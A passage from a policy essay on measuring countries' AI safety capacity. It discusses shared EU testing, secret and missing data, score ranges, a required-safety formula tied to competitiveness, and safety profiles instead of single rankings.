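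*Rethinking AI Readiness* (2025), a study of Argentina, criticises standard readiness indicators for ignoring the context and history of institutions in low- and middle-income countries. Matching the indicators to a country's role would answer part of this criticism, but it should not become an excuse for low standards. People in a poor country can suffer as much from a dangerous model, and their government may have fewer ways to limit the damage.

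### Capacity that countries share

Shared testing can lead to double counting. If the EU's AI Office had 50 testers and an index credited all of them to each of the 27 member states, the EU would appear to have 1,350. Dividing them equally would credit each country with fewer than two, which would be just as misleading because one good test can protect people in all 27.

Measuring coverage avoids the problem. If the AI Office tested nine of the 12 frontier models released in the EU, every member state would score 75 per cent for pre-release testing, with a note that the capacity is shared. France and Germany would both get full credit for these tests, but each would get credit for investigating incidents only if its own authorities could do so.

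An index needs a stricter rule for counting membership in international networks, since a country can join one without receiving anything useful. It could give credit only if the government receives complete test reports and can question the testers. The index's staff could check this by sending a practice request and timing the answer. A country can also lose shared capacity when a partner changes its policy or withdraws, so a country that relies entirely on others should not get the same score as one that has its own testers.

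### Secret capacity and missing data

Some governments, apparently including the United States, test models in secret. An index that counts only public work may therefore give a very capable country a low score. Accepting officials' unverified claims about secret work would not solve this, because any government could then claim capacity it doesn't have.

ITU partly solves the problem of confidential evidence by having its staff check countries' supporting documents before awarding points, without making the documents public. But outsiders can't see the evidence, and one country can't dispute another's score. Intelligence agencies would also be unlikely to send details of their methods to ITU or anyone else. For AI, a national audit office or parliamentary committee with security clearance could confirm how many models the agency tested and how many people did the work. The index could then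 mark these figures as confirmed in secret. This would be less reliable than public evidence but better than an unsupported claim.

Missing data need similar care. A country scores 0 on a question if it gives ITU no documents and ITU's researchers find nothing. This encourages countries to provide information, but it treats a government that publishes little as if it had done nothing. Stanford fills gaps with the median, which instead rewards countries for not providing information. The OECD worksheet for governments puts "No" and "Don't know" in the same box, so a ministry that knows there is no money for the national AI strategy gives the same answer as one that has never checked.

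A range would be more honest than any of these. Suppose a country scores 60 and 30 on two indicators and publishes nothing for a third, and all three have equal weight. Its average lies between two limits:

lowest = (60 + 30 + 0) / 3 = 30

highest = (60 + 30 + 100) / 3 = 63

The index would publish the country's score as "30 to 63". If the country then reports 40 for the missing indicator, its score becomes 43. A government that disliked being compared at the lower figure would have a reason to publish the missing data, and readers would not mistake a gap in the data for poor performance.

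### Whether the requirement should rise with AI development

Countries that build the most powerful models arguably need more safety capacity than others. Their governments can reach developers before release, when a warning is most useful, and a failure there can affect people worldwide. The AGILE Index starts from a similar principle, but its formula does not apply it.

An index could set a required level and report the gap. For example:

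required safety score = 20 + 0.6 × competitiveness score

Country A would need 20 + 0.6 × 90 = 74 points for safety capacity. It has 10, so it falls short by 64. Country B would need 50 and has 50. A country with 10 points for competitiveness would need 26. The numbers 20 and 0.6 are invented, and any real index would need a justification for its own. The advantage of the formula is that the gap widens as a country's AI industry grows, unless its safety capacity grows too.

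The main weakness is that harm also depends on where people use AI. A country with no AI companies may run its power grid and welfare system on imported models, and it would then need an excellent incident response service. Competitiveness scores are also a poor guide to danger because they count things like patents and internet speed. Two separate requirements would be better. The requirement for evaluation capacity and alignment research could rise with the number and power of the frontier models that a country's companies develop. The requirement for incident response could rise with how widely the country uses AI in services where failures can kill people or deprive them of income.

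Even then, every country should have to meet some minimum standard for safety capacity. A single small company can release a dangerous model, and a country may get its first frontier developer before its government has hired anyone to test frontier models.

### A safety profile instead of one rank

Averaging can hide weaknesses within a safety score, just as it can when safety is averaged with strength. Suppose one country scores 90 for evaluation capacity, 10 for incident response and 50 for alignment research, while another scores 50 on all three. Both average 50. The first country is very good at testing AI systems but has little capacity to respond to an accident, and its government needs to know that more than its rank. A profile would show the three scores separately, along with the figures behind them.

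Levy Yeyati has proposed something similar for AI readiness as a whole, called the Adaptive AI Readiness Index. It would measure a common set of foundations, such as infrastructure and skills, and let each country choose modules that fit its priorities. The four modules cover innovation, economic transformation, social resilience and development. Countries would measure progress towards their own goals and not appear in a league table. As Levy Yeyati notes, Uruguay could close its gaps in digital government without having to outperform Estonia. A conventional composite index would exist alongside it for comparing countries.

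This design would reduce the temptation to "invest for the index", Levy Yeyati's phrase for spending on whatever raises a score. But if countries can choose their modules, a government that has neglected safety could leave it out. None of the four modules covers testing models or investigating failures. Every country would have to report safety capacity as one of the common foundations, with the requirements adjusted to the country's role.

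There is a little evidence that a profile can have an effect without a rank to attract attention. Mongolia took part in a trial of the Oxford University metric, which produces no rank. GCSCC's *Reviewing the Impacts of National AI Readiness Assessments* reports that discussion there has since moved from introducing AI towards questions such as the risks of relying on outside services. The country is also preparing an AI strategy that is likely to cover cybersecurity. However, this is GCSCC's account of its own project, and Mongolia might have written such a strategy anyway. According to Cybil Portal's *National AI Cybersecurity Readiness Metric*, the assessment in the pilot phase was a one-day workshop. That is cheap, but too short to check much of what participants say.

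ITU's experience suggests that governments pay attention to an index without ranks. ITU's *Global Cybersecurity Index* reports that member states are building its measures into their national plans. But ranks are hard to abolish. The Estonian e-Governance Academy (eGA), which publishes a rival index, ranked countries by their 2024 ITU scores and published the results. eGA's *Frequently Asked Questions* acknowledges that ITU does not endorse the ranking.

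Readers would probably turn an AI safety profile into a ranking too, so its publishers should choose figures that do little harm when sorted. Ranking countries by their number of safety strategies would encourage governments to write more strategies, while ranking them by the share of frontier models tested before release would encourage governments to test more models, provided that the index also measured the quality of the tests. The profile should appear in the same table as the competitiveness ranking, because few reporters who already know which country came first will open a separate report on safety.
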